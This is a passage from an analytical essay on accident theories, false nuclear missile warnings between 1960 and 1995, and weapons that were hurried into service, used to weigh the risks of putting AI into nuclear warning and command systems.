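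Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers instead asked why some organisations that do dangerous work, including American aircraft carriers and air traffic control, have so few accidents. These "high-reliability organisations" had leaders who put safety first, several people checking the same thing, constant training, and a habit of learning from small errors. Authority also shifted to whoever could see the problem, so even a junior sailor on a carrier can stop a landing.

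The two schools expect different results from the same changes:

| Change | Perrow | High-reliability researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a second checker or sensor | May hide faults and create new ones | Catches errors that the first one misses |
| Automating a step | Usually adds complexity and tightens the coupling | Can help if staff train for its failures |
| More training and discipline | Helps, but cannot prepare staff for unforeseen combinations | Can make serious accidents very rare |

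Redundancy can fail because people become less careful when they know someone else is checking. Suppose an officer who checks alarms alone misses one error in ten. Adding a second officer who is just as careful, and makes independent mistakes, would reduce that to one in a hundred. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and each misses one in three, together they miss one in nine, which is worse than one officer alone. The same could happen when the second checker is an AI system.

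Perrow would also have recognised the danger of common-mode failure when one AI model does several jobs, because a single fault could disrupt all of them. The high-reliability researchers could reply that this calls for better organisation, such as using different models and having operators practise without any of them.

Scott Sagan tested the two theories on US nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The case favoured the high-reliability school, because the forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid a disaster, and there had been no accidental nuclear war. Sagan searched the records for near misses, from the Cuban Missile Crisis to later failures of warning systems, and asked what had caused them and what the organisations had learned.

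In *The Limits of Safety*, Scott Sagan found more near misses involving US nuclear weapons than official accounts suggested. Some came from interactions nobody had planned for, and safety measures had sometimes contributed. He found that military organisations often protected their reputation after an incident instead of learning from it. He concluded that the evidence supported Perrow's normal accident theory more strongly than high reliability theory, though Perrow's had seemed the weaker of the two at the start.

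This is an impressive test, but it shows only that redundancy sometimes caused trouble. Sagan could not show whether it caused more trouble than it prevented, because incidents leave records, while a redundant check that works usually does not.

Both schools concentrate on the organisation that runs the system. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, examines earlier flaws in how armed forces buy systems and how developers write the software. This matters for AI because even a well-drilled crew may be unable to correct a mistake that a supplier made years earlier.

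### Overconfidence, distrust and secure forces

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, written after he left the Pentagon, Horowitz (2026) argues that AI could increase nuclear danger at some points in the technology's life and reduce it at others.

At first, users think the technology is better than it is, and automation bias is the main risk. Then accidents and disappointments reduce their trust while the technology keeps improving, so they trust it too little. In this "trust gap", a commander may ignore software that would have exposed a false alarm in time. Finally, users learn from experience what to expect of the technology, which Horowitz calls calibration.

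Horowitz's example of a trust gap comes from the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. The delay in adopting the newer rifles probably hurt their army. He accepts that some technologies, such as DVD players, don't go through the cycle and that individuals differ. In his research with Lauren Kahn, people with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to overconfidence. He also suggests that a small trust gap could be useful in missile warning, because some doubt protects against automation bias.

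Horowitz thinks that very fast technical progress could reduce accidents by fixing faults early, while very slow progress could reduce them because nobody would field the systems. The worst case is a pace in between, when systems are good enough to attract buyers but still have serious faults.

The cycle is harder to apply if a force keeps replacing its models, because operators might transfer their justified trust in an old model to a new one with different faults. They would then be overconfident again, this time because of their experience.

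Horowitz also argues that a country has little reason to gamble on unreliable AI if it is confident that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike to hit back. One that fears losing them all may accept a less reliable system in return for speed. He expects North Korea or Pakistan to be more tempted than the United States. Russia has announced a nuclear-armed underwater drone, while the US Air Force general in charge of nuclear bombers said in 2016 that he wanted a crew in the new B-21 bomber.

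The Soviet Union's Perimeter system fits this part of the theory, because fear of losing the leadership was a motive for automation. By most accounts, if the system detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Yet such a system could also calm a leader, who would no longer have to fire on a doubtful warning to ensure retaliation. So even if insecure states automate more, not every such step necessarily makes accidental war more likely.

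Horowitz adds that dictators may also want automation because they often distrust their own soldiers, and automation would reduce their reliance on troops who might join a coup. A dictatorship with secure forces might therefore take more risks with AI than a democracy with insecure ones, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of secure forces.

Horowitz replies to the pessimists that "militaries want their systems to work". He argues that a system with large safety flaws is a bad weapon, that commanders dislike losing control, and that armed forces test things before trusting them. In the two-state game, this means that unreliability cuts the advantage to 1.5. His argument is good where failures are obvious and hurt the user quickly, as with a rifle that jams, but weaker for missile warning, where faults may stay hidden until a crisis. Militaries can also want a system to work without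 knowing whether it does. Horowitz concedes that military networks are full of known cyber vulnerabilities, though he thinks commanders will be more careful with an algorithm that might fail without being hacked.

### Evidence against each theory

Horowitz says plainly that there is not yet enough evidence to settle the matter. Some of these theories are also hard to refute. Perrow expected accidents "sooner or later", so a decade without one proves little, and a high-reliability researcher can always say that an organisation which failed was never truly reliable. More specific observations would be damaging:

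| Theory | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Racing models | Forces keep their trials just as long after a rival fields a new system |
| Schelling's reciprocal fear | States with vulnerable forces react to alarms in crises as calmly as states with secure ones |
| Danzig's technology roulette | Serious accidents become rarer as more countries field complex systems |
| Normal accidents | Near misses fall steadily in a complex, tightly coupled system, although staff report them honestly |
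| High reliability | Near misses persist in well-funded forces that put safety first, and added checks cause some of them |
| Horowitz's life cycle | Operators distrust new systems from the start, or stay overconfident after years of use |
| Horowitz on secure forces | States with secure forces automate nuclear warning sooner and with less testing than insecure ones |

Sagan's findings are already evidence against the high-reliability theory. The length of trials should be the easiest to check, at least in the United States, where auditors can compare dates in programme records. Near misses are much harder to check, because a force that starts reporting them honestly will at first look more dangerous than one that hides them.

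## False missile warnings from 1960 to 1995

Of five well-known false warnings of missile attack between 1960 and 1995, four came from equipment that had been in regular use for less than two years. No government fired a missile in response. Staff often spotted the mistake within minutes, partly because some of the reports were absurd. One screen showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed.

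In the table, "minutes to impact" is the approximate flight time of the missiles that the alarm seemed to show.

| Alarm | Cause | Time in service | How far it went | Minutes to impact | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule radar, October 1960 | Echoes from the rising moon | 4 days | Highest alarm level at NORAD | At least 15 | Computers predicted no impacts |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Simulated attack on live screens | 2 months | Fighters and the president's command aircraft took off | 30, or fewer from submarines | Satellites and radars showed nothing |
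| NORAD, June 1980 | Faulty chip | 9 months | Bomber crews started engines | 30, or fewer from submarines | Sensors showed nothing, and screens disagreed |
| Oko satellites, September 1983 | Sunlight that software misread | Under 2 years, or 5 counting limited use | Unclear | 30 | Officers doubted that an attack would be so small |
| Russian radar, January 1995 | A real research rocket | 24 years | President Yeltsin | 10 to 15 if from a submarine | The rocket's track, by most accounts |

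### The moon over Greenland

In 1955 the US Air Force proposed a chain of northern radars to detect Soviet missiles, then shelved the plan because it would cost $1.3 billion. It revived the plan within weeks of the Soviet Union launching the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, describes the rush to build it. The defense secretary approved construction in May 1958, and the station at Thule in Greenland began operating on 1 October 1960. To finish on schedule, crews built some parts while engineers were still developing them.

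Four days later the moon rose into the radar's beams and set off an alarm at level five, the highest at the time. NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computers did not predict where any missiles would land.

The Air Force had asked for a system that rejected false alarms from meteors and the atmosphere. It had also planned to pair the big search radars with tracking radars, which would reduce false alarms, but Thule opened without the tracking radars because of a spending ceiling. When it opened, crews still had to finish calibrating the equipment and run a long series of tests. The Air Force did not declare the station "manually operable" until 31 December, almost three months after it entered service.

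More false alarms followed. Vehicles near the antennas caused some and test equipment caused others. Orbiting satellites and their debris then triggered alarms at both Thule and a new station in Alaska. Engineers found a remedy for each cause, the last in July 1961. Ray mentions no such trouble at the third station, in England, which had tracking radars when it opened in 1963. These false alarms are the clearest example of teething trouble in the record, because they came early, had specific causes and stopped once engineers had dealt with those causes.

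It is less clear how frightening the moonrise was. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) repeats the popular version, in which the radar reported a massive attack with 99.9% certainty. A newspaper story from the early 1960s, *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U.S. Bombers to Runways*, says the radar reported a single missile. Ray gives neither figure. He writes that something entered the lower beam and, 20 minutes later, the upper one, which is very slow for a missile. His account draws on official records and is probably the most reliable, but as an Air Force historian he had little reason to dwell on any panic.

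### A simulated attack on live screens

The Air Force began work on NORAD's next generation of computers, called 427M, in 1968 and planned to have them working by 1976, but the date slipped to November 1981. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) attributes the delay to divided management, with eight contractors reporting to four offices, and to a 1970 order to use the armed forces' standard computers. These were too weak for the job, so NORAD had to postpone 49 of its missile warning requirements. The Air Force nevertheless "accepted the deficient system in September 1979", according to GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981). By GAO's schedule, 26 months of testing remained at that point.

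On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a mass Soviet attack. The attack was a test scenario that had got into the live system. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, NORAD was running the test software on its own computers, and the data moved to the live displays for reasons nobody could explain. Newspapers had wrongly reported that somebody loaded the wrong tape. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure and that he could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980).

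NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests, but officials refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million on a separate test facility.

In *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), William Odom, a military aide at the White House, passed on Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation for President Carter. According to Brown, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that something was wrong. The warning satellites were working normally but had detected no launches, and the radars had detected none of the 200 or more submarine missiles on NORAD's display. Senior officers held an emergency conference and dismissed the attack in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, along with the aircraft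 from which a president would direct a nuclear war, but the president was not aboard.

Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown was much closer to the events, but he wanted to reassure the president. About three months before NORAD gave up trying to reproduce the failure, he wrote that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible.

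The best-known story about that day is also doubtful. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote that a phone call at three in the morning woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. By Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when a third call told him the alarm was false. Those calls would have had to fit into six to eight minutes. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a documented night-time call that Odom received five weeks earlier about a different alarm.

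### Zeros that turned into twos

The alarms of June 1980 are better documented, mainly because two senators investigated them. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explain that NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack report, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip in a communications device began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

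On 28 May the error lasted six seconds and nobody acted on it. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, so crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. When SAC called NORAD, the staff there had seen nothing, because they could not see the messages their own equipment was sending. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, adds that the Pentagon's screen later showed 220 missiles as having already landed.

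Officers had three reasons to think the reports were false: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different things. The staff concerned recognised the error within two or three minutes, according to *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), but the alert went on for half an hour.

An attempt to calm the situation widened the alert. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But such a conference automatically triggered other preparations. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed up for several hours.

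Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same configuration, hoping to make the fault reappear. It did, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Programmers had added a check after 3 June to catch a repeat, but it did not identify the error immediately. Brown told Carter that he now considered the situation "very serious". NORAD changed the filler messages and installed a display of its outgoing data. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

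A chip can fail at any age, so this alarm is weaker evidence about new equipment than the one in November. But sending filler in the format of an attack report was a design mistake, and so was leaving NORAD unable to see its own messages. Thorough trials could have found both mistakes before the chip failed.

### Counting the alarms

Hart and Goldwater also published the most useful figures on how often American staff had to judge a possible attack:

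| Conferences | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| On a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment, with senior officers | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack, with the president | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences dealt with heat sources that resembled a launch, or with changes to the sensors. Conferences on possible threats rose from 6.5 to 11.5 a month, and Hart and Goldwater do not explain why. The new computers may have contributed, and so may the causes Marsh suggested for the rising number of conferences.

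Two of the four threat assessment conferences were not caused by NORAD's computers. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook a falling piece of an old rocket for a missile from a submarine. This alarm woke Odom, who told Brzezinski he had wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". On 15 March 1980 Soviet submarines fired real missiles for training. Odom (1980) notes in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the possible path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. GAO lists 6 June as a fifth such conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, puts it below that level.

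NORAD's spokesmen thought that computers or communications equipment sent out false data two or three times a year, but NORAD had kept no records of such incidents before June 1980. Their guess is therefore the only figure for the kind of failure that would matter most in judging new software.

### Oko and the Petrov dispute

The Soviet Union's first warning satellites, called Oko, started limited operations in 1978 and went on full combat duty in 1982. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) shows how unreliable they were. Of the 13 launched by 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. The satellites also carried a device that destroyed them if they lost contact with the ground. The device destroyed 11 of 31 satellites before engineers removed it in 1983.

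Oko could detect a missile's exhaust against the background of space but not against the Earth. In September 1983 its software misread reflected sunlight as American missiles. Officials had put the system on duty despite its known faults, although Podvig does not show that anyone pressed them to do so. They did have a motive, since from 1981 the KGB's main objective was to avoid missing preparations for a nuclear strike, and some senior Soviet figures feared a Western first strike in the autumn of 1983 (National Security Archive, 2018).

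The usual account is that Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov saved the world by deciding that the United States would not start a war with only five missiles and reporting a malfunction. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Soviet False Alarm Incident and Able Archer 83* (2022) instead says that "some officers on duty" had doubts about the warning. It also says that the word "launch" on the screen was an automatic order to prepare for retaliation. The paper is a weak source on technical details because it calls Oko, a satellite system, a radar system.

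A more important dispute is about what would have happened if Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack. He could not launch anything himself. Podvig writes that Oko "almost generated" a serious false alarm, which suggests that this alarm never became a full alert. He also argues that Soviet commanders needed the warning system to detect an attack large enough to threaten the country's ability to retaliate, but did not require it to find isolated launches. Five missiles might therefore not have been enough to provoke a response, and radars should have picked up real missiles later.

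But Podvig also warns that launch on warning leaves so little time that procedures have to be "almost automatic". Petrov's superiors were frightened that autumn, and nobody can know what they would have done if he had confidently reported an attack. The evidence supports the view that his judgement was valuable, but not that he alone prevented a war.

### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights, and Russian radar operators reported a possible missile. The alarm activated President Yeltsin's nuclear command system, according to Inter Press Service. By most accounts, Norway had announced the launch in advance but the notice never reached the radar crew, and the alarm ended when tracking showed the rocket was not heading for Russia. Without Russian records, it is hard to say how many minutes Yeltsin had left to decide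 or how seriously his officers took the threat.

Most accounts say the radar at Olenegorsk, in Russia's far north-west, detected the rocket. The radar had been in service since August 1970, so new equipment was not the problem. One of its original tasks was to detect missiles from submarines in the Norwegian Sea. The rocket was real and came from roughly that direction, so in a sense the radar worked as designed.

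Satellites probably could not have settled the matter. The Soviet Union had designed a second type of satellite to watch the oceans, but Podvig describes that programme as still essentially experimental in 2002. If so, the Russians had to decide whether to believe the radar with little or no help from satellites. Better software might have matched the rocket to Norway's announcement if someone had entered the announcement into it.

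Podvig's point about the limited role of Soviet warning applies here too, since one rocket is not a massive attack. The usual reply is that an attack could begin with a single missile, set to explode high in the atmosphere and blind the radars with a nuclear blast.

### Do false alarms follow new equipment?

Three of the four systems had their famous false alarm within their first two years of service. If each system served for 20 years and its alarm was equally likely to come at any time, each would have a one in ten chance of an alarm that early. At least three of the four would then have one by chance only about once in 270 times. The evidence is weaker if Oko's service began in 1978 instead of 1982, because then only two of the four alarms came that early, and chance would produce at least two about once in 19 times.

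Even these odds overstate the evidence for the pattern. NORAD planned to replace its computers by 1988, so two years was a large part of their service life. The five cases are also famous ones, not a random sample, and a false alarm from a new system that mistakes the moon for an attack is more likely to become famous than one from a worn-out cable.

A proper test would require data on how many warning systems each country fielded, how long each one served, and how many false alarms it produced each year. Podvig's history lists Soviet radar networks that entered service in 1976 and 1979, and large new radars in 1984 and 1985. No famous false alarm came soon after any of them, either because none happened or because nobody has reported one. The American six-second error of 28 May 1980 stayed out of public view for decades, and Brown had advised Carter to pursue the repairs "with a minimum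 of publicity".

Old equipment also fails. The Oregon radar was close to retirement when it misread the falling rocket. In September 1985 GAO testified that NORAD's false events "have not stopped" and that ageing parts were causing maintenance problems. Engineers often expect machines to fail more often early and late in their lives than in the middle. The record fits that pattern better than one in which only new systems fail.

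It is also hard to blame the false alarms on haste alone. Thule took 29 months from approval to service and NORAD's computers took more than ten years, yet both produced a serious false alarm within about two months of entering service. In both cases the Air Force relied on the system before the trials were over. It had also saved money on tracking radars at Thule and on a separate test computer at NORAD, both of which would have helped.

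The two official investigations drew different lessons about purchasing speed. Hart and Goldwater thought the government bought computers so slowly that most were obsolete before anyone used them, and they wanted missile warning exempted from the normal purchasing rules. GAO found no connection between those rules and the false alarms, and it saw no need for a further exemption. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy follows the senators' view. But the senators' best example of fast purchasing was NORAD's new test facility, which was meant to allow more testing and which officials approved in less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18.

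### Why nobody fired

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war at all in June 1980, because people had corrected the machine errors. Brown told Carter that human safeguards would catch every false alert, whatever its cause. They had a good case, since warning staff held 3,850 conferences in 18 months, of which four involved senior officers and none involved the president.

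The system's design helped because SAC and the Pentagon received data from the satellites and the newest coastal radars directly, as well as through NORAD, so a fault in NORAD's computers could not corrupt the direct data. Sagan found that several false warnings had also occurred during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the safeguards worked even under that greater strain.

But the safeguards depended on people having enough time and some reason for doubt. In November 1979 the conference took almost six minutes to dismiss the warning, but Blair's timeline for a real attack allows about three minutes for assessment. On 3 October, Odom thought he had four or five minutes left in total. Most of these warnings came when no crisis made an attack seem likely.

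The errors were also crude. In June 1980, officers had three clues that the warning was false: the attack was not believable, the numbers differed between screens, and the sensors themselves showed nothing. A fault that produced a believable attack with the same numbers on every screen would have removed the first two clues, and software that merges all the sensor data could remove the third.

Sagan argued that the American alarms might have ended worse if a Soviet missile test had coincided with one of them, or if relations had been more tense. Tension is the better reason to worry, because a coinciding test was improbable. Brown counted 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year, so the chance of one during any particular half-hour was about one in 300. Sagan also complained that officials had blamed a cheap chip or a careless operator instead of the design. The repairs after June 1980 addressed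 more than the chip and the operator, but they came only after the third error in ten days.

On balance, having time and reason to doubt the alarms explains more of the record than the safeguards alone, since the most important safeguard was an officer who could stop and compare two screens. The absence of a launch is again weak evidence that the risk was low, since five alarms without a launch are statistically compatible with a launch risk as high as 45% per alarm. Even that limit is too low, because a nuclear war might have left nobody to study the record.

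In June 1980, Brown worried that staff who had correctly dismissed repeated false alarms might ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same officers would have recognised a real attack if it had begun while they were still looking for the source of the twos. It is not possible to tell from the incidents.

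## Weapons fielded in haste

Armed forces have hurried many weapons into use besides warning systems, and some killed their own users. Haste alone explains less of such failures than one might expect. The US Navy had ten years of peace to test its Mark 14 torpedo, but the torpedo still often failed to explode when the Navy went to war. American engineers developed a working radio fuze for shells and got it into combat about two and a half years after the first experiments.

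### Faster firing at Jutland

The three British battlecruisers that blew up at the Battle of Jutland on 31 May 1916 had been in service for years, but their crews had sped up the firing of the guns.

A battlecruiser carried guns as big as a battleship's, but had thinner armour so it could go faster. The guns' propellant, cordite, came in silk bags that caught fire easily. Under the safety rules, crews had to keep these bags in a magazine deep inside the ship and send up only what the guns needed, through doors that kept flames out.

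Sixteen months earlier, at the Battle of Dogger Bank, a British shell had set fire to propellant in the German ship Seydlitz, burning out two turrets and killing well over a hundred men. The Germans then limited the propellant in each turret and redesigned the doors, according to *Battleship Design and Anti Flash*, an article on a Jutland website. The British commander, Vice-Admiral David Beatty, thought that slow firing had let the German battlecruisers escape at Dogger Bank, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018). British crews stacked extra cordite outside the magazines and sometimes left the doors open in battle.

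More than half of the 6,094 British sailors who died at Jutland were on the three battlecruisers that sank. A confidential naval report, transcribed in The National Archives' *Private Navy Report on the Loss of the Indefatigable 1916*, noted that the ships sank before taking heavy damage and attributed their loss to "a direct train of Cordite from the turret to the magazine".

Other explanations are that British cordite was less stable than it should have been and that the Germans kept much of their propellant in brass cases. Brooks (2016), in *The Battle of Jutland*, attributes part of the gap in losses to British cordite fires being more likely to become magazine explosions. Rasor, in *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*, notes that the navy's own investigators did not agree on a cause, and summarises a 1998 article in which the historian Nicholas Lambert blamed the stacked cordite.

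Beatty's flagship, HMS Lion, is the best evidence for Lambert's view. Its chief gunner, Alexander Grant, had brought back the old safety rules with his captain's support. When a shell wrecked one of Lion's turrets and started a fire, the dying turret commander ordered his men to flood the magazine, and the ship survived. The ship was also lucky that the explosion blew off part of the turret roof and let the pressure out.

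Grant had also trained his magazine crews to follow every safety rule and still deliver cordite faster than the guns could fire it. If Naval Gazing is right, the other ships took a huge risk to gain speed they could have gained through practice. The navy began to enforce the rules soon after the battle.

### A torpedo that nobody rushed

The Mark 14 torpedo was poorly tested even though nobody was in a hurry. The US Navy designed it in 1931. Its magnetic exploder, meant to set off the warhead underneath a ship's keel, dated from the 1920s. A torpedo cost about $10,000, and the navy's Bureau of Ordnance did not want to blow them up. It tested the magnetic exploder live only twice, firing at an old submarine in 1926, and one of the shots failed. The bureau also kept the device so secret that few crews had trained with it.

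When submarine captains began reporting failures in December 1941, the bureau blamed the crews. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had his men fire torpedoes through a fishing net off Australia, and found that they ran about 11 feet too deep. The bureau had set the depth using practice warheads, which were lighter than real ones. Correcting the depth revealed that the magnetic exploder often went off too early. Commanders switched it off in mid-1943, then found that the ordinary firing pin tended to jam on a square hit. That July, the submarine Tinosa hit a stationary Japanese tanker with at least eight torpedoes that failed to explode.

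The navy had a dependable torpedo by the autumn of 1943, about 21 months after entering the war. Nobody knows how many Japanese ships escaped in the meantime, or how many submarines the enemy sank after a dud gave away their position. Each fault had hidden the next, so exposing them all would have taken a series of live shots with repairs in between. Twenty shots would probably have been enough, at a cost of about $200,000.

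### The R-16 explosion

The Soviet Union wanted the R-16 missile because its first intercontinental missile took many hours to prepare for launch. In October 1960 the first R-16 prototype was on the launch pad at Baikonur. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, was under pressure from Moscow and wanted it launched before the anniversary of the Russian Revolution on 7 November.

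After crews had filled the missile with toxic, corrosive propellants, they found electrical faults and a leak. The safe course was to drain the tanks before making repairs, but this would have delayed the launch by weeks. Nedelin had them work on the fuelled missile instead, and sat nearby to watch. On the evening of 24 October a stray electrical command started the second-stage engine, and its flame burst the first stage below. A state commission in 1994 put the death toll at 78, including Nedelin, but other estimates exceed 100. The government announced that he had died in a plane crash.

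Haste caused most of the deaths. The electrical fault might have destroyed the missile even on a relaxed schedule, but far fewer people would have been near it. The hurry did not save time either, since the next R-16 did not fly until 2 February 1961, more than three months after the accident. The missile still entered service that year.

### Minuteman missiles in the Cuban crisis

The US Air Force's Minuteman missile had a flaw in its first stage that cut its range from 6,300 miles to 4,300. Redesigning the stage would have delayed deployment by six months to a year. The Air Force instead moved the first base from California to Malmstrom in Montana, which was closer to the Soviet Union (Hallsell, 2021, *Building Malmstrom's Minuteman Missile Fields in Central Montana, 1960-1963*). This was a good shortcut because it saved months without removing a safeguard.

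The shortcuts taken in October 1962 were riskier. When the Cuban Missile Crisis began, Malmstrom had ten missiles in place, but the contractors had not finished their tests. According to the US Air Force's *Malmstrom remembers Cuban Missile Crisis*, crews were still installing communications on 23 October. The maintenance staff had never seen a live nuclear warhead. General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, nevertheless ordered the base commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, to find a way to launch the missiles.

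The main obstacle was a safety feature that required launch commands from two separate control centres, so that the crew of one could not start a war alone. Malmstrom had only one centre. Andrus's airmen wired the critical part of a second launch unit into it, so that a double crew sitting together could turn four keys at once. The first missile went on alert on 27 October.

After the system passed an urgent check for the risk of an accidental launch, SAC added a safeguard by ordering crews to lock the heavy silo lids shut and disconnect the charges that blew them open. A missile that ignited by mistake would then have exploded in its silo. Before a deliberate launch, a maintenance crew would have had to reconnect the charges and drive away as fast as possible.

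Connor's *Military `bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis* reports Scott Sagan's conclusion that officers at Malmstrom had given themselves the independent ability to launch "immediately". The rewiring supports the claim of independence, but an immediate launch is doubtful while the lids were locked. Four people in one room could not have fired a missile without outside help, but they could have passed on a false order to a maintenance crew that had no means of checking it.

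Nothing went wrong at Malmstrom, so it is an example of a risk that officers accepted, not of an accident. The risk plainly came from haste. Hallsell (2022), in *Missile Crisis spurs untested ICBM usage*, writes that nobody was entirely sure the missiles would work. A second group of ten went on alert on 11 December, presumably with its own control centre, so the base probably needed the improvised wiring for about six weeks.

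### The M16 in Vietnam

The US Army was slow to accept the M16 rifle but then issued it quickly. In 1964 its staff preferred to keep buying the older M14 while they waited for the Special Purpose Individual Weapon, an ambitious new rifle they hoped to approve by the end of 1965. That project took up nearly all the Army's small-arms research from 1962 to 1966, according to the Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968), and it fell behind schedule. Meanwhile the war in Vietnam grew, and in December 1965 the American commander there, General William Westmoreland, urgently requested M16s.

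Many soldiers received the M16 rifle before they had any training on it. An eight-hour course that the Army approved in January 1966 did not require them to adjust the sights or fire on automatic. Rifles arrived without their manuals because of how one command read a regulation, and cleaning materials ran short. The Army's Tropic Test Center had never tested the M16, although the Army was sending it to Vietnam, where the climate was hot and wet.

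The ammunition had changed too. Time's *Powder Pains* reports that in 1964 the Army learned that the chemical company Du Pont could not mass-produce the original powder to specification, and another company's powder replaced most of it. The Army tested alternative powders that spring but did not measure how fast the rifle cycled with them. The replacement made it cycle faster, which put more strain on its parts. Colt's, the rifle's manufacturer, recognised this by September 1965.

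In the autumn of 1966, units in Vietnam reported that spent cartridges were sticking in the chambers of their M16 rifles, and a soldier could not fire again until he had cleared the jam. By June 1967, about half the riflemen in a congressional survey wanted to swap their M16s for M14s. There is no reliable count of how many troops died because their rifles jammed.

The first investigators blamed dirty rifles. The Army's 1968 survey gave equal weight to improving the rifle itself, such as by chroming the chamber and redesigning the buffer, the part that cushions the moving mechanism. An article that the history website Bunk republished argues that bureaucratic pressures spoiled a brilliant design. The US Army panel's findings partly support this, since powder supply and cartridge makers' preferences had influenced which powder the Army accepted. But the panel also found that the M16 had been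 less reliable than the M14 in every evaluation except the first, in 1958.

Haste probably explains the missing training and cleaning kits. It does not explain the change of powder very well, because the Army made that change more than a year before Westmoreland's request. The problems took a long time to correct. Congress spent part of 1967 investigating the jams, and in January 1968, over a year after the first reports from Vietnam, cartridges still stuck often enough to reduce soldiers' confidence. Later that year, at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on the M16, the chairman complained about the pace of production.

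### Two fast programmes that did better

An anti-aircraft shell is most useful if it explodes close to the aircraft, but gunners with ordinary time fuzes had to guess before firing when the shell should explode. In August 1940 a team under the American physicist Merle Tuve set out to build a proximity fuze, a tiny radio set inside the shell that would detect the target. It had to survive an acceleration of about 20,000 times gravity when the gun fired. The cruiser Helena first shot down an aircraft with it in January 1943.

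Tuve's team constantly tested prototypes by firing them from guns, digging them up and looking for what had broken. The navy started production in early 1942, when only about half the fuzes worked in trials. In August the cruiser Cleveland destroyed three drones with four shells fitted with the fuzes. Inspectors then test-fired samples from each production batch.

Fuzes that worked only about half the time were acceptable because the task was narrow. A dud wasted one shell, and most anti-aircraft shells missed anyway. The dangerous failure was an early explosion near the gun crew, so designers added switches that kept the fuze from arming until the shell was well clear of the ship. The crew could also see the result of every shot within seconds.

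The US Navy's Polaris missile, launched from submerged submarines, was another rushed success. After Sputnik, the navy brought its deadline forward by about three years. It accepted a shorter range for the first version and had a shipyard cut open a submarine already under construction to insert a missile section. It also flew many test missiles, several of which failed early on. The first armed submarine went on patrol in November 1960.

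The designers of the W47, the Polaris missile's warhead, discovered that an accident might set off a nuclear explosion. They could not prove a new design safe because the United States had suspended nuclear tests in late 1958. Instead, they put a neutron-absorbing wire inside the core, which a motor would pull out before use. Over the years the wire became brittle and could break, leaving the warhead a dud. By the mid-1960s, some estimates suggested that as many as three quarters of one version would have failed. The navy did not fix the problem until about 1967.

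In May 1962 the navy had fired one Polaris with a live warhead, and it had exploded as planned. But a weapon that works only a quarter of the time still has a one in four chance of passing a single test. The missile and the warhead had the same deadline and the same customer, but engineers could watch the missile fail and improve it, while the warhead sat in a submarine and showed no sign of a fault. The wire was meant to ensure that the weapon would "never" explode by accident, but it made the warhead much less likely to meet the other half of the nuclear standard, that it "always" explode when intended.

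Testing therefore seems to matter more than pace:

| | Realistic trials | Few realistic trials |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried | Proximity fuze and Polaris missile worked well | M16 in Vietnam and W47 warhead had serious faults |
| Not hurried | M1 Garand rifle worked well | Mark 14 torpedo had serious faults |

The Garand, the American infantry rifle of the Second World War, was first designed in 1919. The Army adopted it in 1936, and engineers redesigned its gas cylinder in 1939–40 after finding malfunctions. The table leaves out Jutland, the R-16 and Malmstrom, where the main problem was that people had set aside a safe procedure.

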